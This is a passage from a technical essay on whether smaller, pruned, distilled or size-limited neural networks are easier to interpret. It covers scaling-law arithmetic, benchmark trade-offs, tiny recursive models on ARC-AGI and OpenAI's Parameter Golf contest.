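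Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, are more optimistic about reusing old autoencoders. They deleted half the weights of Gemma 3 1B using Wanda. An autoencoder trained on the original model still reconstructed the pruned model's activations well, missing 2.4% of their variation, up from 1.1% before pruning. They conclude that people can keep using existing autoencoders after moderate pruning with Wanda. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to about 34,000, so it had largely stopped working as a language model. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a pruned model still works.

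Borobia and colleagues also found that features that survived pruning had no more effect on the output than those that didn't. All these tests measure whether explanations of the original model still apply, so they don't show whether a compressed model is harder to understand when studied from scratch. Work on that question is limited. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found little change in the number of neurons that never activate, while *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of mechanistic methods on quantized models as preliminary.

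### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher first gives each possible answer i a score z_i. These scores become probabilities through

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability is spread. The student's scores become probabilities q_i in the same way. Training then adjusts the student to minimise

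Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i)

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose a teacher network is given a picture of a handwritten 4 and outputs scores of 10 for "4", 6 for "9" and 0 for "1". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. At a temperature of 2, they are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. An ordinary label would give the student network only the correct digit, while the teacher's probabilities also show that the picture looks more like a 9 than a 1.

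This loss depends only on the outputs, so the student may compute them differently from the teacher. DistilGPT-2, for example, has 6 layers while its teacher, GPT-2, has 12, and some of the teacher's components have no direct counterpart in the student. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) calls the effect of such cuts on a model's algorithms an open question. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to transfer a particular mechanism from a teacher with 8 billion parameters to a student with 1 billion. This method requires first understanding the mechanism in the teacher, so it can't replace the study of large models.

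There is little evidence that distillation makes networks easier to understand, and some evidence that it can make them harder to understand. In Korznikov and colleagues' small dense block, each neuron combined many neurons of the sparse block it imitated. Zhang used distillation to retrain some of the pruned vision transformers. With 70% of the weights deleted, distillation kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than training on labels did, but the model's circuits were still no smaller.

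### Skills that depend on other skills

An alternative to shrinking a large network is to train a small one on only the task it has to do. Michaud and colleagues used an invented task to test when this works. The network receives four control bits and 64 other bits. Each control bit stands for a different group of four of the other bits, and the network has to output whether the groups whose control bits are on contain an odd or even number of 1s in total. This means it considers four bits when one control bit is on and 16 when all four are.

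The 16-bit skill is easy to build from the simpler skills. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 0 ones, then two of the counts are odd and two are even. Two odd numbers have an even sum, so the total, 6, is even.

Learning the 16-bit skill directly is much harder. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has found 15 of the right bits also does no better than chance, because the last bit can always change the answer. Partial progress therefore produces almost no training signal.

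The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, from 40 random starts. When the training data included the four simple skills, 27 of the 40 networks learned the combined skill, usually within 200 million examples. When the data contained only the combined skill, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples.

The networks were the same size in both cases, so this experiment shows a need for broader training, not more parameters. The extra training covered only skills that the combined task uses, so the result doesn't imply that a model for writing code has to know Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

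### Narrowing a broad network

If a skill does require broad training, one could train a network broadly and then remove what the task doesn't need. This is harder when skills share neurons, because removing a neuron used by an unwanted skill can also damage the one being kept. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated combined skills, each built from three simple ones, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first. A little retraining restored the first skill, but it could often partly restore the second too, even after they had deleted as many neurons as the first could spare. How entangled the skills were depended on the network's random initialization.

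The researchers had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted skill with an added penalty,

λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

where each group g contains one neuron's parameters and λ sets the strength. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 costs 5λ. The pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a neuron's weights shrink together, so training tends to eliminate whole neurons that the skill can do without. After this, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one. The network's connections also became visibly sparser, but the researchers did not test whether people could understand it better.

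In one experiment, pruning a network trained on all ten digits required fewer examples to reach 97% accuracy at recognising even digits than distillation or training from scratch did. Only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

Pruning also did better for predicting Python code. The researchers pruned and retrained Llama-3.2-1B, then compared it with new models they trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Pruning reached the same loss with fewer parameters or less data. This comparison favors pruning because the pruned model keeps weights that Meta had already trained on a lot of text. The researchers claim only that pruning seems more efficient for someone who already has a suitable general model.

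Deleting random parts worked almost as well as deleting the lowest-scoring ones. With half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream removed, retraining brought the loss to about 1.3 in both cases. Llama therefore doesn't seem to have separate Python neurons, at least none that could be identified from the scores. The researchers also tested the pruned models only on Python, so these models are smaller but may not be much more specialized.

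### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers sometimes simplify a network only to explain it, and they may trust the explanation because the simplified version gives the same answers as the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show how this can go wrong. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of 20 types. An attention head in the second layer finds the latest bracket that is still open, partly by using the nesting depth.

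The researchers reduced this head's queries and keys to as few as four dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

The simplified version seems to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Parity is enough to tell depth 1 from depth 2, but not depth 2 from depth 4.

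A simplified model can also make the original look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to give all its attention to the best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code, where simplified heads matched the original less well on other programming languages, especially for predictions that require copying an earlier word. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. Similarly, Lieberum and colleagues' account of a simplified head in Chinchilla worked for the letters A to D but only partly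 for random letters.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that their findings may also apply to models compressed to save computation. If the compressed model is the one in use, an explanation of it can still be correct. But that explanation may not hold for the original model, and the two models may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs even if they agree on familiar ones.

### Whether models must grow before they shrink

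Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued in July 2024 that good small models will depend on large ones, writing that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

His reason is that ordinary text mixes examples of reasoning with many facts, so a model trained on it has to memorise much of the internet. Karpathy expects large models to rewrite this text into a better form for training. Each generation would prepare the data for the next, until even a model the size of GPT-2 could be strong by 2024 standards, though it might have memorised fewer facts about chemistry. Gao and colleagues already use large models in this way, training on Python code that larger language models wrote.

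Large networks may also be easier to train. In a discussion of tiny recurrent networks built by Primozic, one commenter recommends training a large network and then pruning it, saying this usually works better than training a small one directly. Primozic instead trains small networks repeatedly until one starts from good random values.

A single laboratory that trained only small networks could still use data, teachers or weights from other people's large models. If every laboratory trained only small networks, there would be no new large models to prune, imitate or use for rewriting data. If Karpathy is right, small models might then improve much more slowly.

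But Karpathy's argument is a forecast, and it doesn't show that only a large model could supply the right data. In Michaud and colleagues' task, the network learned the combined skill once its training data included the simple skills, which people had designed. Designing training data this way for a whole language would take far more work, and nobody has a list of the skills the data should cover.

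A laboratory could instead train large networks but deploy only small ones. This would keep the benefits Karpathy describes and give people a smaller network to inspect. It would help less if the concern is that nobody understands large networks, because a large network would still determine what the small one learns.

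## What small networks lose on benchmarks

A laboratory that deployed only small networks would lose much more of some abilities than of others. Small language models predict text worse on average than large ones, and a fairly simple formula describes the gap. On benchmarks, they lose most on questions about rare facts and may lose almost nothing on mathematics problems.

### How size affects loss

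In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model whose multiple-choice circuit Lieberum and colleagues studied, came out of this work. They described the pretraining loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because the next token isn't always predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited network size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set the scale of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

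The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published don't fit their results well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this to a fitting program that stopped too early and to the rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. They read 240 of the original results off a published chart, using the position and colour of each point, and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

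For a billion parameters, N^0.3478 is about 1,350, so the model's limited size adds 482.01/1,350, or about 0.36, to the loss. The table shows this term and the total loss after training on a trillion tokens for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Loss due to limited size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.26 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 2.06 |

Each tenfold increase in size divides the term by about 2.2. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.20, so the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 22% higher. More text can't fully make up for a smaller network. With unlimited text, the billion-parameter model would approach a loss of 2.17, which the 10-billion-parameter model would reach after training on about 100 billion tokens.

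The dispute over the constants casts less doubt on the size term, because the new fit mainly changed E and the term for limited text. The original constants give 0.79, 0.36 and 0.16 for the same three sizes, all of which are within the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. But the constants describe one way of training models in 2022, and the formula may not be the best available. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a newer formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting the loss of larger models in one collection of training runs.

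### From loss to scores

Benchmark scores don't follow loss in a straight line. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, predict scores from loss with an S-shaped curve:

score = d + c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l)))

L is the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, and d is roughly the score from guessing. The highest possible score is c + d, and l is the loss at which the curve is steepest. The constant γ is negative, so the score rises as the loss falls.

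As an invented example, take a test with four choices per question, where d is 25%, c is 75%, l is 0.8 and γ is −10. A model with a loss of 1.2 scores 26%. Successive reductions of 0.2 in loss raise the score to 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. The same improvement in loss raises the score by 8 points near the bottom of the curve and by 29 in the middle.

Benchmarks hardly distinguish between models at the bottom of the curve. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and most did no better than guessing. To fit the curve, the researchers had to add larger models trained by other organisations.

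Small differences in accuracy per step also matter more on problems with many steps. If a single mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35% of ten-step problems, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 82%. Pretraining loss also covers text unrelated to a benchmark, so Xiao and colleagues measure loss only on the answers and the reasoning steps that GPT-4o wrote for them.

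### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

A network can calculate the product of two numbers using a general method, but it has to store or look up the year a particular museum opened. If the year could be any from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give one of several estimates of how many bits a parameter can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained models on artificial facts with the same form as "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored at most 2 bits per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a museum's opening year takes up four or five parameters, and a billion parameters could hold about 220 million such years if they stored nothing else.

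*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation by training models on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. For example, a sequence of 100 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 1,100 bits to write down. If a trained model's predictions reduce that to 300 bits, the model has memorised 800. With more training sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

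In a third experiment, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' approach but gives the examples random labels to memorise. The models memorised only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

The three figures differ largely because they measure different things. With random sequences, a network only has to reproduce the tokens, and every token counts towards the total. To store a fact, it has to connect a name with a property in a way that lets it answer questions, which probably uses some of its capacity. With random labels, it must recognise each example, but only the label counts. The length of training also affects the figures. All three are far below the 16 bits that a parameter often occupies, so counting possible functions gives only a loose upper limit on memorisation.

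### Facts and reasoning at different sizes

A small network should therefore lose the most accuracy on rare facts. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, from widely known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted knowledge better than the number of parameters used for each token.

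Part of this close fit comes from how Bojie Li chose the questions. If a more capable model in a reference group got a question wrong and a less capable one got it right, he discarded the question as ambiguous. This removes some bad questions, but also evidence against a link between size and knowledge. The link is probably real, since earlier work he cites found a similar one within a single family of models, but the true fit may be lower than 91%.

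OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, from 2025, show how differently size can affect factual and reasoning benchmarks. The table gives their scores without tools, from OpenAI's model card. The reasoning scores are for the highest reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 116.8 billion parameters | 20.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.1% | 71.5% |
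| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 16.8% | 6.7% |

The smaller model is almost as good at mathematics but gets less than half as many factual questions right. On the science questions, which require both knowledge and reasoning, the gap is larger than in mathematics but smaller than on factual questions. The two models differ much more in total parameters than in the number active on each token, so the results fit Bojie Li's finding that knowledge depends on total parameters, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish it.

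The mathematics scores also depend on long training in reasoning and on writing many intermediate steps before answering. They don't show that an ordinary small model would do as well, or that the smaller model would match the larger one on harder problems.

### How the size needed for a score has fallen

Comparing models of one generation misses how much small models have improved. Xiao and colleagues measure the improvement by a model's density:

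density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3 (6 billion divided by 2 billion).

The researchers calculated this density for 29 open language models released since 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they call the densing law. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, did about as well as Mistral-7B, from September 2023, with about a third of the parameters. If the trend held for a year, the size needed for a given score would fall to about a twelfth.

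But density can rise without better use of each parameter. The reference models are assumed to have trained on one trillion tokens, so a model that trains on more text appears denser. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have the same loss as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. Its density would therefore be about 1.5 without any improvement in method. Training on material similar to the benchmarks would also make a model look denser. The largest reference model had 828 million parameters, so effective sizes above that are extrapolations. Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models they chose.

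Bojie Li accepts the law for reasoning but not for facts. If it held for his factual questions, the scores of models of a given size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 models with known release dates, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. A small model from 2026 may therefore reason as well as a much larger one from 2023 but answer far fewer factual questions correctly.

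The improvement in reasoning may make new small models harder to interpret than old ones of the same size. If training packs more ability into the same number of parameters, there is probably more to explain in each one. Zimmermann and colleagues saw ResNet-50 become less interpretable as its accuracy improved during training.

### A tiny network on ARC-AGI

The most striking recent scores for small networks are on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzle benchmarks. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for years.

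*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 with about 7 million parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, scored 37.0% and 4.9%, but the best large models at the time already scored higher than TRM.

The model represents the puzzle as x, its current answer as y and its working notes as z. It has a single network f with only two layers, which it uses in two ways:

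z ← f(x + y + z)

y ← f(y + z)

The model updates the notes six times, then the answer once. Since x appears only in the first formula, the network can distinguish the two updates by whether x is present. Three rounds make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. It therefore applies the same two layers up to 336 times, which gives it the depth of a network with up to 672 layers. During training, it receives a correction after every step, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has so far.

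A larger version of the network did worse on very hard Sudokus. Trained on only 1,000 puzzles, the two-layer version solved 87.4%, while a four-layer version with half as many updates per round solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network fits the training puzzles too closely. Larger networks may therefore lose their usual advantage on narrow tasks with few training examples.

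The figure of 7 million parameters leaves out TRM's puzzle embeddings. TRM learns a separate embedding, a list of 512 numbers, for each puzzle and for each of about 1,000 altered versions of it, with the grid rotated or the colours swapped. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 6.8 million parameters in the network and 448.7 million in the embeddings, or 98.5% of the total. TRM uses only one embedding for a given version of a puzzle, so about 7 million parameters are active on one input.

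TRM needs these embeddings to solve the puzzles. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a published copy of TRM that solved 40% of the puzzles. When they gave it the wrong embedding for each puzzle, it solved none. They suggest that an embedding may work like a stored program for one puzzle, which the shared network then runs.

TRM's training data include the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers it has to find, so it can learn embeddings for those puzzles. It couldn't solve an entirely new puzzle without more training. It also answers all the altered versions of a puzzle and takes the most common answer. Without this vote, the copy that Roye-Azar and colleagues tested solved 29.25% of the puzzles instead of 40%.

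*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes an even smaller network, CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters. It is trained from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle. Training minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the puzzle, excluding the final answer. If a rule such as "mirror the grid" explains the example pairs, describing it takes fewer bits than describing every square, and the same rule fills in the missing answer. CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way. But its parameters differ for each puzzle, so an explanation of one trained network may not apply to the next.

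Small networks have improved since then, but large ones have improved much more. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes STRM, which replaces y and z with a single state and does slightly better than TRM. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with a 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for these puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90% on both versions, according to Alberto's mid-2026 newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

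| System | Parameters in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | – |
| TRM | 6.8 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | About 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| NVIDIA's competition entry | 4 billion | – | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The scores aren't fully comparable, since NVIDIA's is for private puzzles and TRM's are for public ones. Large laboratories now tune their models for these puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, so some of the large models' gains may also be limited to them. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol can also write software and answer questions about history, while TRM needs separate training for every kind of puzzle. The version of TRM that did best on Sudokus solved none of the mazes in another test.

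TRM is good evidence that one narrow task may need far fewer parameters than a general model has. Its small size is less helpful for understanding it than it seems, because a complete explanation of the 7-million-parameter network would not cover the embeddings, which may contain most of TRM's information about each puzzle.

### Retrieval, tools and longer computation

A small model can search documents for facts, use a program for calculations, or spend longer on each problem, rather than store everything in its parameters. These methods make up for different weaknesses and have different effects on how easy the whole system is to understand.

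A small network can retrieve facts from documents instead of storing them in its parameters. A 100-character sentence that gives a museum's opening year takes 800 bits at 8 bits per character, compared with about 9 bits for the year alone. But a person can read, correct or delete the sentence, which is hard to do with a fact spread across a network's parameters. They can also remove the document and repeat the question to see whether the answer changes, a form of ablation that requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

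Retrieval leaves some things unexplained. The search program is often a neural network itself, and it may be unclear why it returned one document rather than another. The language model still has to detect when it lacks information, select what to search for and interpret the results. If it has already stored an answer about the museum, its output may not reflect the document.

Tools can do the same for procedures. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark, consists of games whose rules the player has to discover. In the 2026 competition for open systems, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gave its first milestone prize to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python. The system turns the game state into variables, and the model writes code to examine them and test its ideas. A person can read and rerun that code, so this part of the system is much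 easier to check than the same calculation inside a network. Explaining why the model wrote that code still requires studying its parameters.

The largest models can use such methods too, so these methods don't necessarily close the gap. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a test that cost $26,000 and let the model carry notes from one step to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

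Longer computation can substitute for parameters when the model already has what it needs to work out the answer. On very hard Sudokus, Glass and colleagues' STRM solved 85.1% with 8 improvement steps, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64, using the same parameters each time. Longer computation helps less when the model lacks the right information or method. It can't produce a museum's opening year that the model never stored, for example. On ARC-AGI-1, the copy of TRM that Roye-Azar and colleagues tested improved only from 38.25% of puzzles correct after one step to 40.5% after the last.

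How easy a longer computation is to follow depends on its form. When a language model writes out its reasoning, anyone can read the text, but it may not show what determined the answer. One test is to change a step and see whether the conclusion changes. TRM doesn't write out its reasoning. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, calculate that a version for Sudoku carries 99,328 numbers from one step to the next, half for the answer and half for the notes. A person can turn the answer into a grid after every step and watch it improve. The notes, where the model does most of its computation, don't correspond to any grid.

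TRM applies the same layers 21 times in a single improvement step, so small errors in an explanation of those layers can also build up. The same is true of the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network, which also reuses its weights.

The software around a model can matter as much as its parameters. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official settings, which discarded its reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Both tests used the same model, so its parameters alone can't explain the difference.

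## Choosing a size when readability and benchmark scores conflict

Suppose a laboratory can train networks of many sizes and wants one that people can inspect. It could choose the smallest network that reaches a required score, or add a penalty for size to the loss and choose the network with the lowest total. It could also publish the whole capability–interpretability frontier and let each user choose from it. These methods can lead to different choices from the same measurements, and the choice also depends on how size is defined.

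### A required score or a price on size

A required score suits tasks with a clear threshold, such as AdderBoard's 99% of sums correct. For a language model, the scaling law gives the size that a required loss takes. Write the loss as E + A·N^(−α), where E now includes the loss from limited text. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted and a trillion training tokens, E is 1.90, A is 482 and α is 0.3478. A loss of at most L then takes

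N = (A/(L − E))^(1/α)

parameters, which is about 1.7 billion for a loss of 2.2 and 5.5 billion for a loss of 2.1. No size is enough for a loss below 1.90. The weakness of this method is that it ignores near misses. Relaxing the limit from 2.1 to 2.11 would save about 700 million parameters, but a laboratory that follows the rule strictly would never find out.

A price on size takes such savings into account. Suppose the laboratory minimises

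J(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + λ ln N

where λ sets the price. Because the penalty is logarithmic, each doubling costs the same amount, 0.69λ, whatever the starting size. At the minimum the slope is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + λ/N = 0

Multiplying by N gives αA·N^(−α) = λ, so the best size is

N* = (αA/λ)^(1/α)

There is only one minimum, since each further doubling reduces the loss by less but costs the same.

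| λ | Price of a tenfold increase in size | Best size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.9 billion | 2.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 250 million | 2.48 |

Doubling λ makes the best network about seven times smaller. The constants matter much less. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give best sizes of 1.8 billion and 230 million parameters, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that three ways of counting the models' parameters give nearly the same fit. The shape of the penalty matters more than the constants. If every parameter adds the same penalty, for a total of λN, doubling λ reduces the best size by only about 40%. No experiment can determine λ or the shape of the penalty, because they reflect how much the person choosing cares about size.

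A penalised sum, which adds λ to the loss for each circuit edge, can also miss a good compromise. Suppose model P has a loss of 2.0 and circuits averaging 400 edges, Q has 2.4 and 50, and T has 2.3 and 150. Someone who needs a loss of at most 2.3 and can't check more than 200 edges should choose T. But P has a lower sum than T when λ is below 0.0012, and Q has a lower sum than T when λ is above 0.001, so T never has the lowest sum. A published frontier would include T, though finding the frontier takes many training runs.

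### A penalty on circuits instead of parameters

Parameters are only a stand-in for what makes a network hard to read, so the penalty could fall on circuit size instead. Suppose the average number of edges in a circuit is C = c·N^s. The penalty λ ln C is then λ ln c + λs ln N, and the best size becomes

N* = (αA/(λs))^(1/α)

If circuits grow in proportion to the network (s = 1), nothing changes. If they grow with its square root (s = ½), this has the same effect as halving λ, and the best size for λ = 0.2 rises from 250 million to 1.9 billion. If circuits stay the same size or shrink as the network grows, there is no best size, and only the cost of training sets a limit.

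Gao and colleagues found that circuits shrank when they widened their models without adding nonzero weights. A laboratory can set the total number of parameters and the number of nonzero weights separately in such models, so it could make the model as wide as its budget allows, then use the penalty to choose the nonzero count. For ordinary dense networks, results from studies of different model sizes conflict too much to give a reliable value of s.

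Circuit size is also easier to get wrong than a parameter count. If a laboratory trains 50 models and keeps the one with the smallest measured circuits, it will favour simple models, but also models whose circuit size the pruning program has underestimated. Drori's nonsense task showed that such programs can find circuits that the complete model doesn't use.

### Comparing models at equal loss

A network that has learned nothing is easy to explain, so a comparison of readability has to hold capability roughly constant. Gao and colleagues did this by comparing models with similar pretraining loss and by pruning every circuit to the same task loss. One can also hold readability constant and compare capability. Barez and colleagues describe the advantage of larger sparse models using both kinds of comparison.

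Two models with the same average loss can differ on a particular task, so someone comparing how models recall facts should choose ones with similar factual scores as well as similar loss.

Comparing models at equal loss also leaves out training compute, which is at least 100 times higher for weight-sparse models. Suppose a sparse model matches a dense model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. Both have a loss of about 3.4 by the refitted formula. A laboratory with enough compute to train the sparse model could instead train a dense model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, for a loss of about 2.5.

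Some measures of readability can't be used to compare different types of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts nonzero coefficients in linear models and nodes in decision trees, but compares models only within each family, because 20 coefficients and 20 nodes aren't equally hard to understand.

Even within one type of network, the choice of model can depend on the measure used. Korznikov and colleagues' two models had the same loss, but someone choosing by parameter count would pick the dense one, while someone choosing by how well short descriptions predicted the neurons' activity would pick the sparse one.

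### A benchmark with a size limit

From 18 March to 30 April 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest that fixed the size limit and ranked entries by their loss (OpenAI, 2026). Weights and training code together had to fit in 16 MB, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. More than 1,000 people took part, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

Entries had to predict text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The score was the number of bits per byte (BPB), where lower is better:

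BPB = (loss per token) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A model that gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would score 8 bits per byte (BPB). Dividing by bytes allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. According to *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar's (2026) analysis of the submissions, a token covers about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. A score of 1.22 with the small vocabulary is a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, while a score of 1.06 with the large one is a loss of about 2.7. The model with the better score has the higher loss per token because each of its tokens covers more text. Comparisons at equal loss therefore need the same tokenizer or a measure such as BPB.

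OpenAI's baseline scored 1.22. The record on the final leaderboard is 1.0565, about 14% lower, set by a participant called codemath3000 (OpenAI, 2026). It used a design that TanishGudise had submitted shortly before in *Record candidate*. The organisers excluded TanishGudise's entry because its training data overlapped with the test text, and codemath3000 reran the design on clean data.

| | Baseline | Record design |
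|---|---|---|
| Layers | 9 | 11, three of them used three times |
| MLP neurons per entry of the stream | 2 | 4 |
| Vocabulary | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Bits per weight before compression | 8 | 6 for most, 7 for embeddings |
| Parameters, calculated from the layer sizes | About 17 million | About 36 million |
| Adaptation during scoring | None | Further training and a table of repeated phrases |

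The 16 MB limit on file size led participants to use more parameters. The winning network has about twice as many as the baseline, although both fit within the limit. Participants rounded weights to six bits and used the space this saved for more layers and wider MLP blocks. GPTQ reduced the damage from rounding by adjusting the remaining weights to make up for each error, and LQER stored a small correction for part of the error that was left. Compression then brought the file down to about 3.5 bits per parameter.

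The new vocabulary also no longer has unrelated tokens for "the", "The" and "THE". It stores the lower-case word and records the capitals with a marker before it, so no information is lost.

Some of the improvement came from the way participants ran the test. The baseline split the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each separately, so the first tokens in a block had almost no context. Moving a 1,024-token window forward 64 tokens at a time gives almost every token at least 960 tokens of context. This takes 16 times as many runs of the network, but without any change to the weights it lowered the score by 0.032, almost a fifth of the total improvement.

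### Complexity outside the counted bytes

The 16 MB limit applies only to what participants submit. In the record design, the network keeps training during testing. It scores a piece of a document, updates a set of small added matrices on that piece, and then scores the next. These matrices take up no space in the file, and the program resets them for each document. The program also updates the main network once, using documents it has already scored. Explaining every weight in the submitted file would therefore not explain the network that predicted most of the text.

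The program also keeps a table of which tokens have followed recent sequences of tokens. When the table strongly favours one token, the program adds 2.625 to that token's score, which multiplies its odds by about 14. If the network gives the token a probability of 30%, the boost raises it to about 86%. If the table is wrong, the correct token's probability falls to about a fifth of what it was. In TanishGudise's logs, this happened on about 1.3% of tokens.

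In those logs, the network scored 1.0609 before rounding and 1.0693 after it. Further training and the table then lowered the score to 1.0567 during testing, which more than made up for the rounding. These figures come from the excluded entry, so the exact values may differ on clean data. Testing took almost nine minutes on the eight chips, nearly as long as training.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that the largest gains came from outside the neural network, especially from counting repeated phrases. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those with one such method scored 0.080 better on average than those without it. This figure needs caution because many of the entries with the method must have relied on scores that OpenAI never verified. If the other entries averaged less than 1.10, these averaged less than 1.02, which is better than the official record. In TanishGudise's single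 runs, the permitted version of the table seems to have improved the score by only about 0.001.

Participants also made their code harder to read to save space. TanishGudise's commits describe stripping the spaces and long names from a training script, then compressing it into a two-line program that unpacks itself. A separately installed program handled part of the weight compression. The contest didn't score readability, so none of this counted against an entry. The terms required only a short description of the approach.

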